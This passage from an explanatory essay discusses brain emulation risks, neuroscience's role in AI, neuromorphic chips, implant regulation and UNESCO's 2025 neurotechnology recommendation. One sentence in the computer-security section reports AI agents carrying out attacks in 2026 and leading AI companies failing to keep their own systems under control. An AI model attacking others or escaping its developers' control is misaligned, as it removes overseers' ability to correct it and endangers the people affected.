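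Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk depends largely on which part of the research comes last. If computers are the last missing part, the first emulations will be slow and few, and the world will have time to adjust. If chips are already plentiful when emulation becomes possible, thousands of copies could appear at once. They therefore think emulation would be safer if it came sooner. By the LessWrong essay's estimate, the world's AI chips could have run about 900 emulations at the end of 2025 and could run 5,000 at the end of 2027, so each year of delay makes the change more sudden.

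They make a weaker case for scanning many brains before anyone fully understands them. More scans would then be ready to run when emulation started to work, so the first group of emulated people would be larger and presumably less dominated by copies of one person.

The danger also depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their chips, and open research makes it safer. But if computing power is easy to steal, a group could run its emulations on other people's machines, and openness may make things worse. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards open research. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 weaken that recommendation, because even leading AI companies failed to keep their own systems under control.

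### What brain research gives ordinary AI

A lead in neuroscience could also help a country build better conventional AI. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and an early design for recognising images drew on findings about the visual system of cats. But both ideas spread through published papers, as the transformer later did, so the laboratories that discovered them got no lasting advantage.

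Brain research has contributed much less to recent progress. It had little influence on transformers, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI designs as fundamentally different from brains. The summary also suggests that detailed brain models could help researchers copy evolution's solutions to hard computing problems. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, so a country short of chips would gain a great deal if it learned how. The LessWrong essay, however, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

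Some companies and universities build chips that imitate neurons. Intel's Hala Point system (2024) has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) has more than 2 billion. China has the larger machine, but no leading AI developer is known to train its frontier models on such chips. Neuron counts are also a poor measure of intelligence, because these artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones.

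### Surgery and software

An implant takes longer to release than an AI model. The company first needs permission for trials, then has to find volunteers, operate on them, watch for harm over months or years and convince a medical regulator that the device works. Approval in another country does not help it sell the device at home. By contrast, an American AI developer can usually release a new model to millions of people on the day it chooses.

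Implants are also harder to replace than AI models. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its artificial retinas around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete implants in their eyes. A leading implant company can therefore have great power over its users, because they cannot easily switch to a rival.

An emulation would be software, so its owner would have the same choices as an AI developer, from keeping it private to publishing it for anyone to run. At first, it would be much harder to steal than an AI model. One emulation would take up an estimated 3 to 5 petabytes, according to the LessWrong essay. Copying 4 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 37 days, while copying a 2-terabyte AI model takes 27 minutes. A thief would also need at least 10,000 advanced chips to run the emulation at human speed. These protections would weaken as researchers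 made emulations smaller and chips improved.

No medical regulator has rules for a person who exists only as software. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so regulators would first have to decide whether anyone may volunteer to die in order to be copied.

### UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the standard covers devices from design to disposal and applies to governments, companies and research organisations, but it is not legally binding.

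The Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, provide fair access to treatment, and prevent misuse by employers and businesses (CADE Project's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*). It also warns about products that influence behaviour or make people dependent on them. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) names surveillance, coercion and military use among the dangers. In a brochure with its German and Canadian counterparts, the Commission says national rules are not enough because data that reveal mental states can travel around the world in milliseconds.

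These concerns apply much more to headsets and implants than to emulations. The commission describes neurotechnologies as devices and systems that measure, analyse or influence the nervous system. A running emulation would do none of these things to a living person, so it is unclear how much the Recommendation would protect the emulation, or protect other people from its owner.

A country without a leading neurotechnology company can still set binding terms for the companies that sell there. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. California and Colorado have extended their privacy laws to neural data. UNESCO cannot set binding terms for governments, and the United States is due to leave the organisation at the end of December 2026.
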